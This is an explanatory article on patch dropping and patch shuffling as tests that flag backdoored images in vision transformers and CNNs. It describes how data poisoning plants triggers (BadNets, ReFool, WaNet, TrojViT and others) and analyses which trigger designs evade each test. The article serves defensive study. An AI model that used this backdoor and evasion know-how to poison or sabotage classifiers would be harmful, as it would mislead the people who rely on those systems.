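# Patch dropping and patch shuffling as tests for backdoored images in image classifiers

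## Backdoored classifiers and the task of judging a single image

Patch dropping and patch shuffling test whether an image contains a hidden pattern that controls an image classifier's output. A classifier is a program, nowadays a trained neural network, that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures normally but returns a label chosen by an attacker, the target label, whenever a picture contains a particular pattern, the trigger. An image is backdoored if it contains the trigger and clean if it doesn't. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) proposed the two tests together as one detector, which repeatedly deletes or rearranges pieces of an image at random and counts how often the label changes.

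### How a backdoor gets in

A neural network learns its labels from examples, so an attacker who can slip altered examples into the training set can teach it an extra rule. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the basic recipe. The attacker copies some training images, puts the trigger on each copy, changes its label to the target label and adds the copies to the training data. Training then adjusts the network to lower its total error,

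$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(F(x), y) \; + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell(F(P(x)), y_t),$$

where $F$ is the classifier, $\ell$ its error on one example, $y$ the true label, $y_t$ the target label and $P(x)$ the image $x$ with the trigger on it. The trigger is the one thing that all the poisoned images share, so the easiest way to shrink the second sum is to learn that the trigger means $y_t$. The first sum does not penalise this, because the trigger never occurs there.

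Doan and colleagues write the stamping step as

$$P(x) = x \circ (1-m) + \Delta \circ m,$$

where $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern, $m$ is a mask that marks where the pattern goes, and $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Take a photo of a traffic sign, 32 pixels by 32, with a yellow square of 3 by 3 pixels as the trigger in the bottom right corner. The mask is 1 on nine pixels and 0 on the other 1,015. Where it is 0 the photo stays as it was; where it is 1 the photo disappears and the yellow takes its place.

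Gu and colleagues tried nearly this on a detector of US road signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the foot of the sign. Their backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the same network trained without the backdoor. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a customer without such a network for comparison would have no way of noticing the drop. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

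Users usually check a model from a third party by testing whether its accuracy on held-out images is as good as promised. Those images are clean, so the check never activates the backdoor.

An attacker needs to poison only a small share of the training images. Doan and colleagues altered fewer than 10% of them. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues poisoned 600 images, or 0.05% of the large photo collection ImageNet. Their stamped trigger worked on 27% to 70% of test images, depending on the network.

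Papers differ in what they assume about the attacker. Gu and colleagues let the attacker run the whole training process. Doan and colleagues assume a weaker attacker who supplies poisoned data but cannot change the network's design, the training settings or the software that later runs it. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a practitioner who downloads a trained network and never sees its training data. A test that uses only the network's outputs can in principle be applied in all of these cases, though it may not work equally well on the triggers that each kind of attacker can build.

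### Triggers in one spot and triggers everywhere

The yellow square is a local trigger: it sits in a small region and leaves the rest of the picture alone. A whole-image trigger covers all or most of the picture, usually so faintly that a viewer overlooks it. Six attacks recur in the experiments on patch dropping and shuffling:

- BadNets stamps a small fixed pattern, such as a square, on training images and relabels them.
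- ReFool is a whole-image attack: Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, lay a natural-looking reflection over the photo, as if the camera had stood behind a window.
- WaNet bends the picture slightly; Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, use one fixed, smooth warp as the trigger.
- BadViT uses a local trigger that the attacker has tuned to draw a vision transformer's attention to itself. It also has a fainter variant, which *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes as limiting the strength of the trigger.
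- TrojViT splits its trigger into small pieces: Zheng, Lou and Jiang (2022), in *TrojViT*, place them on the parts of the image that matter most to the network, and plant the backdoor by altering the network's stored weights.
- BadCLIP, as Huang and colleagues describe it, aims a tuned local trigger at CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text.

The mask formula covers the simplest whole-image triggers if the mask may take values between 0 and 1. With $m = 0.1$ everywhere, each pixel becomes 90% photo and 10% trigger. ReFool uses a slightly different formula, $x + x_R \otimes k$, which adds a reflection to the photo without replacing any of it. Here $x_R$ is a second picture and $k$ is a filter that fades, blurs or doubles it as glass would. WaNet does not fit the mask formula because it has no separate pattern $\Delta$. Its trigger is $B(x) = W(x, M)$, where the function $W$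 takes the colour of each point in the new image from a place in the original photo, and the warping field $M$ sets that place. People find this warping hard to spot. When Nguyen and Tran asked volunteers to sort clean images from tampered ones, the volunteers were wrong on 28.0% of the WaNet set, against 7.7% for reflections and 7.4% for a stamped pattern.

The TrojViT trigger is hard to classify as either local or whole-image. It covers only about half a percent of the image, as a local trigger might, but its pieces lie in several places. A test that deletes one small part of the image may therefore not remove the whole trigger.

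Attacks with the same name can also have different set-ups. Liu and colleagues poison only photos that already belong to the target class and leave their labels unchanged, so a person who checks the training set finds no wrong labels. Doan and colleagues use the reflection but change the labels to the target label, so their results for "ReFool" are about that variant.

### How the two kinds of network read an image

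Removing or rearranging patches of an image may change a network's prediction, depending on how the network combines information from different patches.

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each unit in a layer responds only to a small window of the layer below, and all the units in a channel share the same filter, so a filter that reacts to a yellow square reacts to it anywhere in the image. Later layers combine these local responses into larger shapes. In a backdoored digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to detecting the trigger. They found no such filters in their backdoored road-sign network, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present.

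A vision transformer (ViT) works differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into a grid of equal squares, called patches, and treat them like the words of a sentence. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives $224^2/16^2 = 196$ of them. The network multiplies the pixels of each patch by a learned matrix $E$ to get a vector, then adds a position code, which is another learned vector that belongs to that place in the grid. One extra vector, the class token, goes in front. It stands for no part of the picture and serves to collect a summary. The input to the first layer is therefore

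$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}},$$

with $x^1$ to $x^N$ for the patches and $E_{\text{pos}}$ for the position codes.

The layers that follow mix these vectors by attention. From each vector the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares every query with every key, turns the results into positive weights that add up to one, and replaces each vector's content with the weighted average of all the values:

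$$\text{softmax}\!\left(qk^\top/\sqrt{D}\right)v,$$

where $D$ is the length of a query. Several of these operations, called heads, run side by side in each layer. After the last layer the prediction depends on the class token alone.

This design lets any patch feed directly into the class token from the first layer on, however far it is from the rest of the object. A corner patch with a trigger on it can therefore take a large share of the attention weight. The order of the patches enters only through the position codes. Without $E_{\text{pos}}$, a ViT would give an image with its patches shuffled the same label as the original, because a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. Every layer of a CNN is built to combine neighbouring positions, whereas a ViT has to learn from data which patches are next to each other and how much that matters.

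In papers on vision transformers, "patch" means a cell of the grid, but in papers on backdoors it often means the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues, for example, write of a "trigger patch" and of "patched" images without referring to a grid. Doan and colleagues noticed the clash and kept the second meaning only in "patch-based", their term for attacks with local triggers; they call whole-image triggers "blending-based". From here on, "patch" always means a cell of a grid. The grid need not be the network's own, since a defender can cut the image into larger or smaller cells before giving it to the network.

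### What the defender has to go on

Suppose a classifier labels a photo "speed limit". The photo may show a speed-limit sign or, if the classifier is backdoored, a stop sign with a yellow square on it. The label alone does not distinguish the two cases, and no person is looking at the photo.

The defender has a trained network and can give it any image and read the label it returns. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this black-box or query-only access, as opposed to white-box access to the network's internals or its training data. The defender may also have a small calibration set of images they presume are clean. Doan and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 images from held-out validation data. The defender does not know the trigger, the target label, or whether the network has a backdoor.

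Much of the work on backdoors addresses problems related to judging a single image. Nguyen and Tran sort defences by when they act. Some clean the training set, which requires access to it. Others examine the finished model before deployment. Neural Cleanse, for example, reconstructs a possible trigger for every label and flags the model if one of them is abnormally small. Testing-time defences, including patch dropping and shuffling, judge each image as it arrives. Success at one of these tasks does not carry over to the others. Even a perfect test for single images leaves the backdoor in place, so it has to keep running for as long as the network is in use. Correctly detecting that a model is backdoored does not identify which images were attacks.

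### Four measures

Two measures describe the attack and two describe the detector. The counts below are invented.

| Test images | Number | Correct label | Target label | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,000 | 940 | not needed | 80 |
| Backdoored | 200 | not needed | 190 | 170 |

Clean accuracy is the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly, here 940 of 1,000, or 94%. The attack success rate is the share of backdoored images that receive the target label, here 190 of 200, or 95%. An attacker wants both to be high. Abbasi and colleagues count every test image in the success rate, including those that already belong to the target class, so a classifier without a backdoor would score about 10% if it had ten equally common classes.

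The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of backdoored images that the detector flags, here 170 of 200, or 85%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags, here 80 of 1,000, or 8%. Doan and colleagues instead report the true negative rate, the share of clean images that the detector does not flag, which would be 92% here. Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much without the other, because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. The detection rate also counts the ten backdoored images on which the trigger failed, so missing them lowers the rate even though they did no harm.

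The share of alarms that are false depends on how common backdoored images are. Huang and colleagues put triggers on 5% of their test images. At that rate, 10,000 images would include 500 backdoored ones and 9,500 clean ones. The detector in the table would flag 425 of the backdoored images and 760 of the clean ones, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

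## Patch dropping: why losing a few patches should unmask a local trigger

The backdoored classifier labels the stop sign with the yellow square "speed limit". Suppose we repeatedly black out a few random patches of the original photo and classify the result. In most trials the square survives and the label stays "speed limit". In a few trials the square is blacked out, the remaining pixels show only a stop sign, and the label should change. A clean photo of a real speed-limit sign should keep its label throughout, because enough of the sign remains to recognise. An image whose label changes unusually often is therefore suspect.

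The argument needs three premises:

- A clean image keeps its label when it loses a small part of its content.
- A damaged trigger stops working.
- Random dropping damages the trigger often enough to show in a limited number of trials.

Experiments on vision transformers support the claim about clean images, and simple probability gives the odds of dropping part of the trigger. Researchers disagree about how easily damaging a trigger stops it from working.

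### What dropping does to an image

PatchDrop cuts an image into a grid of $l$ rows and $l$ columns, which gives $L = l \times l$ patches, and removes $M$ of them at random. On an 8 × 8 grid with $M = 6$, for example, the image loses 6 of 64 patches, or 9.4% of its area. The detector repeats this $T$ times with a fresh random choice each time. If $\hat{y}_0$ is the label of the untouched image and $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$ are the labels after each drop, the label-change count is

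$$F_d = \left|\{\,t \le T : \hat{y}_t \neq \hat{y}_0\,\}\right|,$$

that is, the number of trials whose label differs from the original one. A count above a threshold, which the defender computes from clean images, raises the alarm.

Doan and colleagues model their patch dropping on the method Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) used in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, which sets every pixel of a dropped patch to zero, turning it black. The image keeps its size, and a vision transformer still receives a vector for every position in its grid, though some of these vectors now represent black squares.

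A vision transformer also allows patches to be removed entirely instead of blacked out. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) cut the image into patches, add the position codes and then delete the vectors of the unwanted patches. The remaining vectors keep their codes, so the network still has each one's position. A CNN cannot do this because its filters need an unbroken image to slide across. Blacking out has a practical advantage for a defender because it needs only query access, whereas deleting vectors means changing how the network runs.

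If the dropping grid differs from the network's own patch grid, a dropped cell can cut across the network's patches. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, an 8 × 8 grid has cells of 28 × 28 pixels, each touching between four and nine of a vision transformer's 16-pixel patches. Naseer and colleagues tested such mismatches and found that their vision transformers were most robust to dropping when the dropped squares were whole multiples of the network's patches, but kept their advantage over a CNN on an unrelated 8 × 8 grid. Shifting the grid slightly gave similar results, except that ViT-L, a model with over 300 million parameters, lost a good deal of accuracy.

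### How well clean images survive

Naseer and colleagues were studying how networks cope with partly hidden objects, not backdoors. They blacked out random patches in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and averaged the accuracy over five runs. With half of each image blacked out, DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, still classified 70% correctly. ResNet50, a widely used CNN of about the same size, scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing among a thousand classes. The larger DeiT-B fell only from 81.7% on whole images to 75.5% with half of each image left, and to 37% with a tenth left.

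The attention maps suggest a reason. In DeiT-B, the early layers attended to all areas of the image, including the black ones, while the later layers concentrated on the parts that remained. The class token after the last layer also changed little. With a quarter of the patches dropped, its correlation with the token for the whole image was 0.90, while the corresponding correlation for ResNet50 was 0.32.

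However, accuracy is only an indirect guide to $F_d$. If accuracy falls by six points, the label has changed on at least 6% of the images, and probably on more, since a change from one wrong label to another doesn't affect accuracy. Jain and colleagues measured label changes directly. ResNet-50 changed its labels quickly even when they blacked out the least important patches first, while a small vision transformer with the same patches deleted kept most of its labels until much of the image was gone. Blacking out the patches instead of deleting them made the transformer's labels somewhat less stable, but they were still far more stable than ResNet-50's.

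These networks had no backdoor, but Doan and colleagues repeated the test on backdoored networks with three datasets: CIFAR10 (small photos in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). On CIFAR10 and GTSRB, the vision transformer's accuracy on clean images dropped only slightly even with almost half of the image gone. The three CNNs (Vgg11, ResNet18 and the large pre-trained BiT) lost much more accuracy. The vision transformer did worse on TinyImageNet than on the other two, so the premise about clean images is weaker there.

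CNNs are fragile partly because of how they are trained. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out, its predictions changed far less often when patches were dropped. A defender could in principle prepare a CNN for the dropping test this way, but would have to retrain a network that may contain a backdoor.

### How often a drop hits the trigger

If the trigger lies inside a single patch, a trial removes it with probability $M/L$. With 6 of 64 patches dropped, that is 9.4%. If the trigger touches $s$ patches, it escapes untouched only when all $M$ dropped patches come from the other $L - s$, so the chance of a hit is

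$$h = 1 - \binom{L-s}{M}\Big/\binom{L}{M}.$$

Over $T$ independent trials, the chance of at least one hit is $1-(1-h)^T$. For a one-patch trigger and ten trials, this is $1 - 0.906^{10}$, or 63%, so the trigger stays intact through all ten trials on more than a third of backdoored images. With 50 trials, that share falls below 1%.

The table covers triggers of different sizes, with 6 of 64 patches dropped in each case. The last column shows how much of the trigger a hit removes on average.

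| Patches that the trigger touches | Trials with a hit | At least one hit in 10 trials | Average share of the trigger lost in a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 18% | 86% | 52% |
| 4 | 33% | 98% | 28% |
| 9 | 61% | over 99.9% | 15% |
| 64 (whole image) | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |

Dropped patches are more likely to hit a larger trigger but less likely to cover it completely. Every point of the image has the same 9.4% chance of going black, so the average fraction of the trigger lost per trial is the same in every row. A small trigger is blacked out completely in a few trials, while a large one loses a small part of its area in many trials.

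Even a small trigger may straddle several patches. In the experiments in *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the BadCLIP attack puts a 32 × 32 pixel square at the centre of a 224-pixel image. If the square is exactly centred, an 8 × 8 grid splits it equally among the four middle cells. BadEncoder, also tested there, puts a white 10 × 10 pixel square in the lower right corner of a 32-pixel image. The same grid then has cells only 4 pixels wide, and a square flush with the corner touches nine of them.

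Random dropping is equally likely to hit a trigger anywhere in the image, as long as the trigger touches the same number of patches. An attack such as *PASTA* (2026), whose trigger works in any patch, is therefore no more likely to avoid random drops than an attack whose trigger has a fixed position.

Dropping more patches raises the hit rate, but it also damages the clean content. On an 8 × 8 grid, Doan and colleagues got consistently good results across their datasets by dropping about 10% of the patches. The accuracy curves alone would suggest dropping more, since their vision transformer could lose nearly half of a CIFAR10 image with little harm on average, and dropping half would hit a one-patch trigger in about half of the trials. A likely explanation for the lower rate is that a minority of difficult clean images change labels easily, which the average doesn't show. Those images produce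 the false alarms, and heavier dropping would affect them first.

### Whether damage stops the trigger

The hit rate matters only if a hit changes the label. Each of the four middle cells contains a quarter of the BadCLIP square. If losing one quarter disables the trigger, 33% of trials will disable it, and ten trials will do so at least once on 98% of backdoored images. If the trigger still works with three quarters of the square and fails only when half is gone, a trial has to drop at least two of those cells. That happens in 4.1% of trials, so ten trials would disable the trigger at least once on 34% of backdoored images.

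Doan and colleagues found that losing even a little image content significantly reduced the attack success rate of the BadNets corner square on vision transformers, while backdoors in CNNs were more robust. Their main text doesn't give the square's size, which affects how to interpret the fall. If a trigger failed only when its own patch was dropped, dropping 6 of 64 patches could cut the success rate of a one-patch trigger by no more than 9.4%. A steeper fall at that drop rate would imply either that the square covers several patches and fails when it loses one of them, or that black patches elsewhere weaken its effect.

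How much a trigger can change and still work also depends on how the attacker trained the network. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, in *You Are Catching My Attention*, the paper that introduced BadViT, tested backdoored networks on tuned triggers that the networks had not been trained with. A network trained with a faint trigger still gave the target label to between 96% and 99.7% of images carrying stronger ones. For a network trained with a strong trigger, switching to a weak one cut the success rate from 100% to 0.12%. These triggers differed in pattern as well as strength, so the experiment does not measure what happens when part of a single trigger is missing, but it does suggest that no single tolerance will hold for all backdoors.

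### Are backdoored images less stable or more stable?

The dropping test assumes that the predicted label changes more often for a backdoored image than for a clean one. Doan and colleagues report that the predictions of their backdoored networks did vary more on backdoored images. Huang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for mild dropping, which they call masking. They argue that a working trigger draws nearly all of the network's attention, so blacking out the rest of the picture barely changes the output. The output stays nearly constant until the masking has affected almost half of the trigger, then jumps as attention returns to the ordinary content. For a clean image, the output changes gradually from the start because the prediction draws on many parts of the picture.

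Much of the conflict disappears once one asks what each side compares. Both accept that an intact trigger holds the label in place and that a broken one releases it. Let $h$ be the chance that a trial hits the trigger, $b$ the chance that a hit breaks it, and $c$ the chance that a clean image changes its label in a trial. If the label never moves while the trigger works, and always moves when it breaks, a backdoored image changes its label in a share $hb$ of trials. It is less stable than a clean image when

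$$hb > c,$$

and more stable when the inequality goes the other way.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a vision transformer changes its label for an easy clean image in 2% of trials. If a one-patch trigger is dropped in 9.4% of trials, the image carrying it changes label almost five times as often as the clean one, as the dropping test requires. If the BadCLIP square fails only when half of it is gone, its image changes label in 4.1% of trials, which is hard to distinguish from 2% with only ten trials. On a CNN that changes its label for clean images in 30% of trials, the image with the one-patch trigger would change label less often than a clean image.

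The drop rate also matters. Huang and colleagues use a 16 × 16 grid and look for stability in the first few steps, when at most 5 of the 256 patches have been dropped. A one-patch trigger has only about a 2% chance of being among them, so a backdoored image will nearly always look stable at that stage. When they switched to a coarser 8 × 8 grid, their method's detection rate for BadCLIP on a vision transformer fell from 95.8% to 86.4%. They attribute such losses to larger masks covering the trigger at the start, which is what the dropping test relies on.

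Doan and colleagues count label changes, while Huang and colleagues track changes in the embedding, a vector that the network computes before it assigns a label. A clean photo's embedding can drift with every lost patch while its label stays the same, because the label changes only when the embedding crosses the boundary between two classes. A clean image can therefore have a less stable embedding than a backdoored image but a more stable label.

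Yuan and colleagues' results only partly support the claim that every working trigger captures attention. In DeiT models, a white square that exactly covered one patch drew much more attention than the same area had before. Neither a square that crossed patch borders nor a faint picture blended over the whole image effectively shifted attention. Yet the attack still worked. On DeiT-T, the smallest of these models, a 16-pixel square succeeded on 96.3% of images when aligned with the patch grid and on 91.1% when shifted by 8 pixels. So a trigger can control the label without visibly dominating attention, and in such cases ordinary content may keep more influence than Huang and colleagues suppose.

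Yuan and colleagues also ran the dropping test against BadViT, whose trigger fills exactly one of the network's patches. They set the threshold from 1,000 clean ImageNet images and tested on 500 clean and 500 backdoored ones. With 10% of the patches dropped and ten trials, the test flagged 12.8% of the backdoored images and 15.0% of the clean ones. With 1% dropped and 100 trials, it flagged 99.6% of each group. The column for clean images is labeled "TNR", which normally means the share not flagged, but Yuan and colleagues discuss it as the share falsely flagged.

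The label-change count was thus useless for telling the two kinds of image apart, as expected if $hb$ and $c$ were about equal. But trigger hits alone cannot explain the result at the 1% drop rate. At that rate, 100 trials remove a one-patch trigger at least once on only 63% of images, so something else must have caused over a third of the alarms on backdoored images.

### Why whole-image triggers survive

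A reflection or a warp spreads over every patch, so a trial that drops 6 of 64 patches leaves 90.6% of the trigger in place. No trial can remove the whole trigger, as one can with a yellow square, so repeating the trials does not help. If the network responds to what remains of the trigger, the predicted label stays the same in every trial.

Doan and colleagues saw roughly this with reflection triggers. Dropping patches had less effect on the backdoor, and vision transformers and CNNs no longer differed consistently, although the vision transformers were steadier in both clean accuracy and attack success. They compare the trigger to an ordinary foreground object, which a network can also recognise with parts missing. Huang and colleagues likewise expect a whole-image trigger to fail only when almost half of it is gone. A defender could drop that much, but clean images would lose just as much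 content, and many of their predicted labels would change on TinyImageNet or with a CNN.

The count $F_d$ for such an image may therefore be no higher than for a clean one, and may often be lower. The dropping test flags only high counts, so it treats an image with an unusually stable label as safe.

A trigger made of scattered pieces, as in TrojViT, lies between these cases. Its pieces touch more patches, so dropping is more likely to remove part of the trigger, but each dropped patch removes less of it. Whether dropping exposes the trigger depends on how many pieces must remain for the network to predict the target label.

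### Why attack success can rise on convolutional networks

One result from Doan and colleagues conflicts with this argument. In several experiments with the BadNets square, the attack success rate on CNNs suddenly rose as they dropped more patches. Dropping more patches can only remove more of the trigger, so one would expect the rate to keep falling. They suggest that CNNs and backdoors both rely on smaller regions of the image than vision transformers do. This could explain why a trigger survives on a CNN, since an intact square in the corner works without the rest of the image, but it does not explain why dropping more patches would make the attack succeed more often.

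The black squares themselves may be raising the measured success rate. When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of the patches in ImageNet photos, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The CNN appeared to classify the grid of black squares, which looks a little like a crossword, instead of what remained of the photo. The vision transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes. If a backdoored CNN also assigns heavily blacked-out images to a few labels, and the target label is one of them, the measured success rate rises even when the trigger is gone. This would also fit the rise occurring in only some experiments.

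Jain and colleagues tested no backdoored networks, so this remains a conjecture. A control experiment could check it by blacking out the same number of patches in clean images and counting how often those images receive the target label. If clean images receive that label about as often as backdoored ones do, the trigger does not explain the rise. Doan and colleagues plot clean accuracy and attack success, but neither measure shows which wrong labels the damaged clean images received.

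## Patch shuffling: why a trigger can outlive the picture it sits in

A faint reflection laid over a whole photo survives patch dropping because every remaining patch still contains some of it. PatchShuffle uses this persistence to detect such triggers. It cuts the image into patches, puts them in random order and classifies the result. Shuffling breaks a stop sign into scattered red and white fragments, so the label should change. If the label stays the same over many shuffles, it probably depends on something other than the sign.

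Under shuffling, an image is therefore suspicious if its label hardly changes, rather than if it changes unusually often, as under dropping.

### What a shuffle does to an image

PatchShuffle divides the image into the same kind of grid as PatchDrop. It draws a random permutation $\pi$ and fills position $i$ with the patch from position $\pi(i)$. $F_s$ counts label changes across shuffles, as $F_d$ does across drops. The detector flags the image if $F_s$ is below $k_s$, a threshold the defender sets near the low end of the counts for clean images.

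Shuffling rearranges the patches but keeps every pixel, so the image's mix of colours stays exactly the same. On an 8 × 8 grid, an average of one of the 64 patches stays in its place, and two patches that were side by side end up side by side in the same order in only 1.4% of shuffles. A 2 × 2 grid disrupts the image much less, because each quarter stays whole and there are only 24 possible orders, one of which is the original.

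Let $c_s$ be the chance that a shuffle changes the label of a clean image, and $b_s$ the same chance for a backdoored one. The test works only if $b_s$ is clearly smaller than $c_s$, so shuffling must change the labels of clean images often. Patch dropping, by contrast, works best when clean images keep their labels.

### Why order matters to a vision transformer

In a vision transformer, the patch $x_i$ at place $i$ enters the first layer as the vector

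$$z_i = E x_i + p_i,$$

where $E x_i$ encodes the pixels and $p_i$ is the position code of that place. Since order enters only through the codes, listing the vectors in another order, each with its own code still attached, changes nothing.

Shuffling the image is different because the patches move before the network adds the codes. Place $i$ now receives

$$z'_i = E x_{\pi(i)} + p_i.$$

When the patches are shuffled, the patch that started at place $j$ lands at place $\pi^{-1}(j)$, and its vector becomes $E x_j + p_{\pi^{-1}(j)}$. The content part, $E x_j$, stays the same, and only the position code changes. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, point out that shuffling the patches is therefore equivalent to shuffling the position codes. Without these codes, attention would not depend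 on the patches' order, as *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) also notes.

So the damage from shuffling depends on how heavily the network relies on its position codes. Naseer and colleagues found that a vision transformer without these codes still classified ImageNet photos reasonably well, and that it tolerated shuffling better than one with them.

All of this holds only if the shuffled pieces are whole patches of the network's own grid, or blocks of them. A CNN has no position codes to swap, but its filters slide across the borders between pieces, so after a shuffle every filter window that crosses a border covers unrelated parts of the picture.

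### Lost layout and torn content

Shuffling a vision transformer's input always destroys the layout, meaning which patch belongs where. If the shuffled pieces don't line up with the network's patch grid, a single network patch also ends up with pixels from different parts of the picture, so the vector $E x_i$ itself changes.

The table shows this calculation for a 224 × 224 pixel image and a network with 16-pixel patches. A seam is a border between two shuffled pieces that cuts through a network patch.

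| Width of a shuffled piece | Grid | Network patches with a seam | What stays together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 2 × 2 | none | whole quarters of the picture |
| 32 pixels | 7 × 7 | none | blocks of four network patches |
| 28 pixels | 8 × 8 | 67% | pieces that cut across network patches |
| 16 pixels | 14 × 14 | none | single network patches |
| 8 pixels | 28 × 28 | 100% | quarters of a network patch |

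Layout damage increases steadily down the table, but the amount of torn content rises and falls. Just changing the grid from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8 puts a seam through two-thirds of the network's patches.

Qin and colleagues tested shuffling on a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches that classified 84.1% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly. When the photos were shuffled in 32-pixel pieces, it still classified 57.8% correctly, although people could usually no longer tell what the pictures showed. With 24-pixel pieces, which don't line up with the network's patch grid, its accuracy fell to 32.9%, while a comparable CNN got 9.2%. Smaller pieces also destroy more of the layout, so these results don't show how much of the transformer's drop from 57.8% to 32.9% came from splitting the network's patches.

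Naseer and colleagues provide better evidence. When they varied the shuffle grid, accuracy peaked when the grid matched the network's own 14 × 14 grid. That grid destroys more of the image's layout than coarser grids do, so loss of layout alone cannot explain the peak. They attribute the peak to the patches' content staying intact.

The detector's patch size is therefore a compromise. Large pieces leave many clean images recognisable, so these keep their labels as backdoored images do, and the test cannot easily separate the two. Very small pieces may break up the trigger. Ideally, a piece is smaller than the features the network uses to recognise clean images and larger than those it uses to recognise the trigger. Doan and colleagues found that shuffling was consistently effective on vision transformers when the pieces were about the size of the network's own patches. This fits the compromise,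 since pieces of that size scatter the object thoroughly but, if aligned with the network's patches, leave the content of each patch whole.

### Reflections survive, on vision transformers at least

Doan and colleagues found that shuffling sharply reduced the vision transformer's accuracy on clean images but only slightly reduced the success rate of the ReFool reflection attack. This held for all three datasets and across patch sizes, and the results at small sizes surprised them most. On CNNs, the gap between clean accuracy and attack success was smaller, and for Vgg11 it was sometimes very narrow. A defender who shuffles images for a CNN therefore has a smaller difference to detect.

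Doan and colleagues found that shuffling reduced accuracy on clean images more for vision transformers than for CNNs, whereas earlier work by Naseer and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues found that vision transformers coped better. Part of the disagreement is wording, since a fall in accuracy from 84.1% to 57.8% can be described as robustness when compared with random guessing, or as a sharp drop when compared with the unshuffled score.

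The datasets may also matter. A CIFAR10 photo is 32 pixels wide and is often enlarged to 224 for networks pre-trained on ImageNet. A 16-pixel patch then covers just over two original pixels in each direction and holds little besides colour, while an ImageNet patch of the same size can show an eye or a bit of fur. Traffic signs are fragile because a "30" and an "80" share the same red ring and much of the same black and white, and differ in how the strokes fit together. These differences don't explain why the ranking of the two kinds of network would flip, because a shuffled, enlarged CIFAR10 photo would be just as hard for a CNN. A defender would have to measure $c_s$ on their own network and images instead of relying on either result.

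### Whether the network learns the trigger independently of place

Doan and colleagues suggest that vision transformers learn the "spatial invariance" of triggers extremely well, meaning that the network recognises the trigger wherever its parts lie. But shuffling scrambles the reflection along with the photo. If the reflection shows a street, the street is chopped up as thoroughly as the stop sign underneath, so whatever the network still responds to must fit inside the pieces.

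When the shuffled pieces match the network's patch grid, the permutation argument shows how the trigger could survive. Each patch keeps its content vector, so the order makes no difference if the network has learned to detect some trace of the reflection in that vector and mostly ignores the position code. But the trigger also survived shuffles with smaller pieces. If those pieces were smaller than a network patch, shuffling them changed the content vectors. In that case, insensitivity to patch order can't be the whole explanation, and the network would have to respond to something smaller than a patch.

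Reflections leave several traces of that kind. The ReFool formula adds a second picture to the photo, which brightens it, and may blur or double the reflection's edges. The overall brightening survives any rearrangement, even of single pixels. Doan and colleagues did not establish which trace their networks used, so this explanation remains a guess. WaNet's warp would be a harder case, because it adds no light and a small piece of a gently warped picture looks much like the same piece unwarped.

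The network should rely less on layout to detect the trigger than to recognize the sign. During training, it needs only one reliable cue to separate poisoned images from the rest, and any cue that appears in every patch will do, but it needs more than that to tell dozens of traffic signs apart. Vision transformers can learn from cues that don't depend on layout. Qin and colleagues trained one only on shuffled images, and it still classified 79.1% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly, five percentage points less than a normally trained network.

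The backdoored network might instead give the target label to almost any jumbled image, with or without a trigger, much as ResNet-50 labelled heavily blacked-out photos "crossword puzzle". The attack success rate would then stay high after shuffling even if the reflection no longer had any effect. The detector would still work, because backdoored images would keep the target label while most clean images would switch to it. But it would also wrongly flag clean images that belong to the target class, since they would keep their label too.

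Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One is to shuffle clean images and count how many receive the target label. The other is to shuffle only the reflection and lay it over an intact photo. If the network still returns the target label, it recognises the trigger regardless of how its patches are arranged.

Whole-image triggers don't survive shuffling on every kind of network. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, tested Vim, a network that reads the patches as a sequence and carries a running memory from one to the next. Order is therefore part of the computation itself and does not enter through position codes alone. Their whole-image trigger was a picture of Hello Kitty blended over ImageNet photos. Shuffling 16-pixel patches had these effects:

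| Attack on Vim | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture (whole image) | 86.41% | 47.67% | 76.43% | 66.41% |
| Corner pattern (local) | 99.16% | 80.77% | 75.06% | 66.25% |

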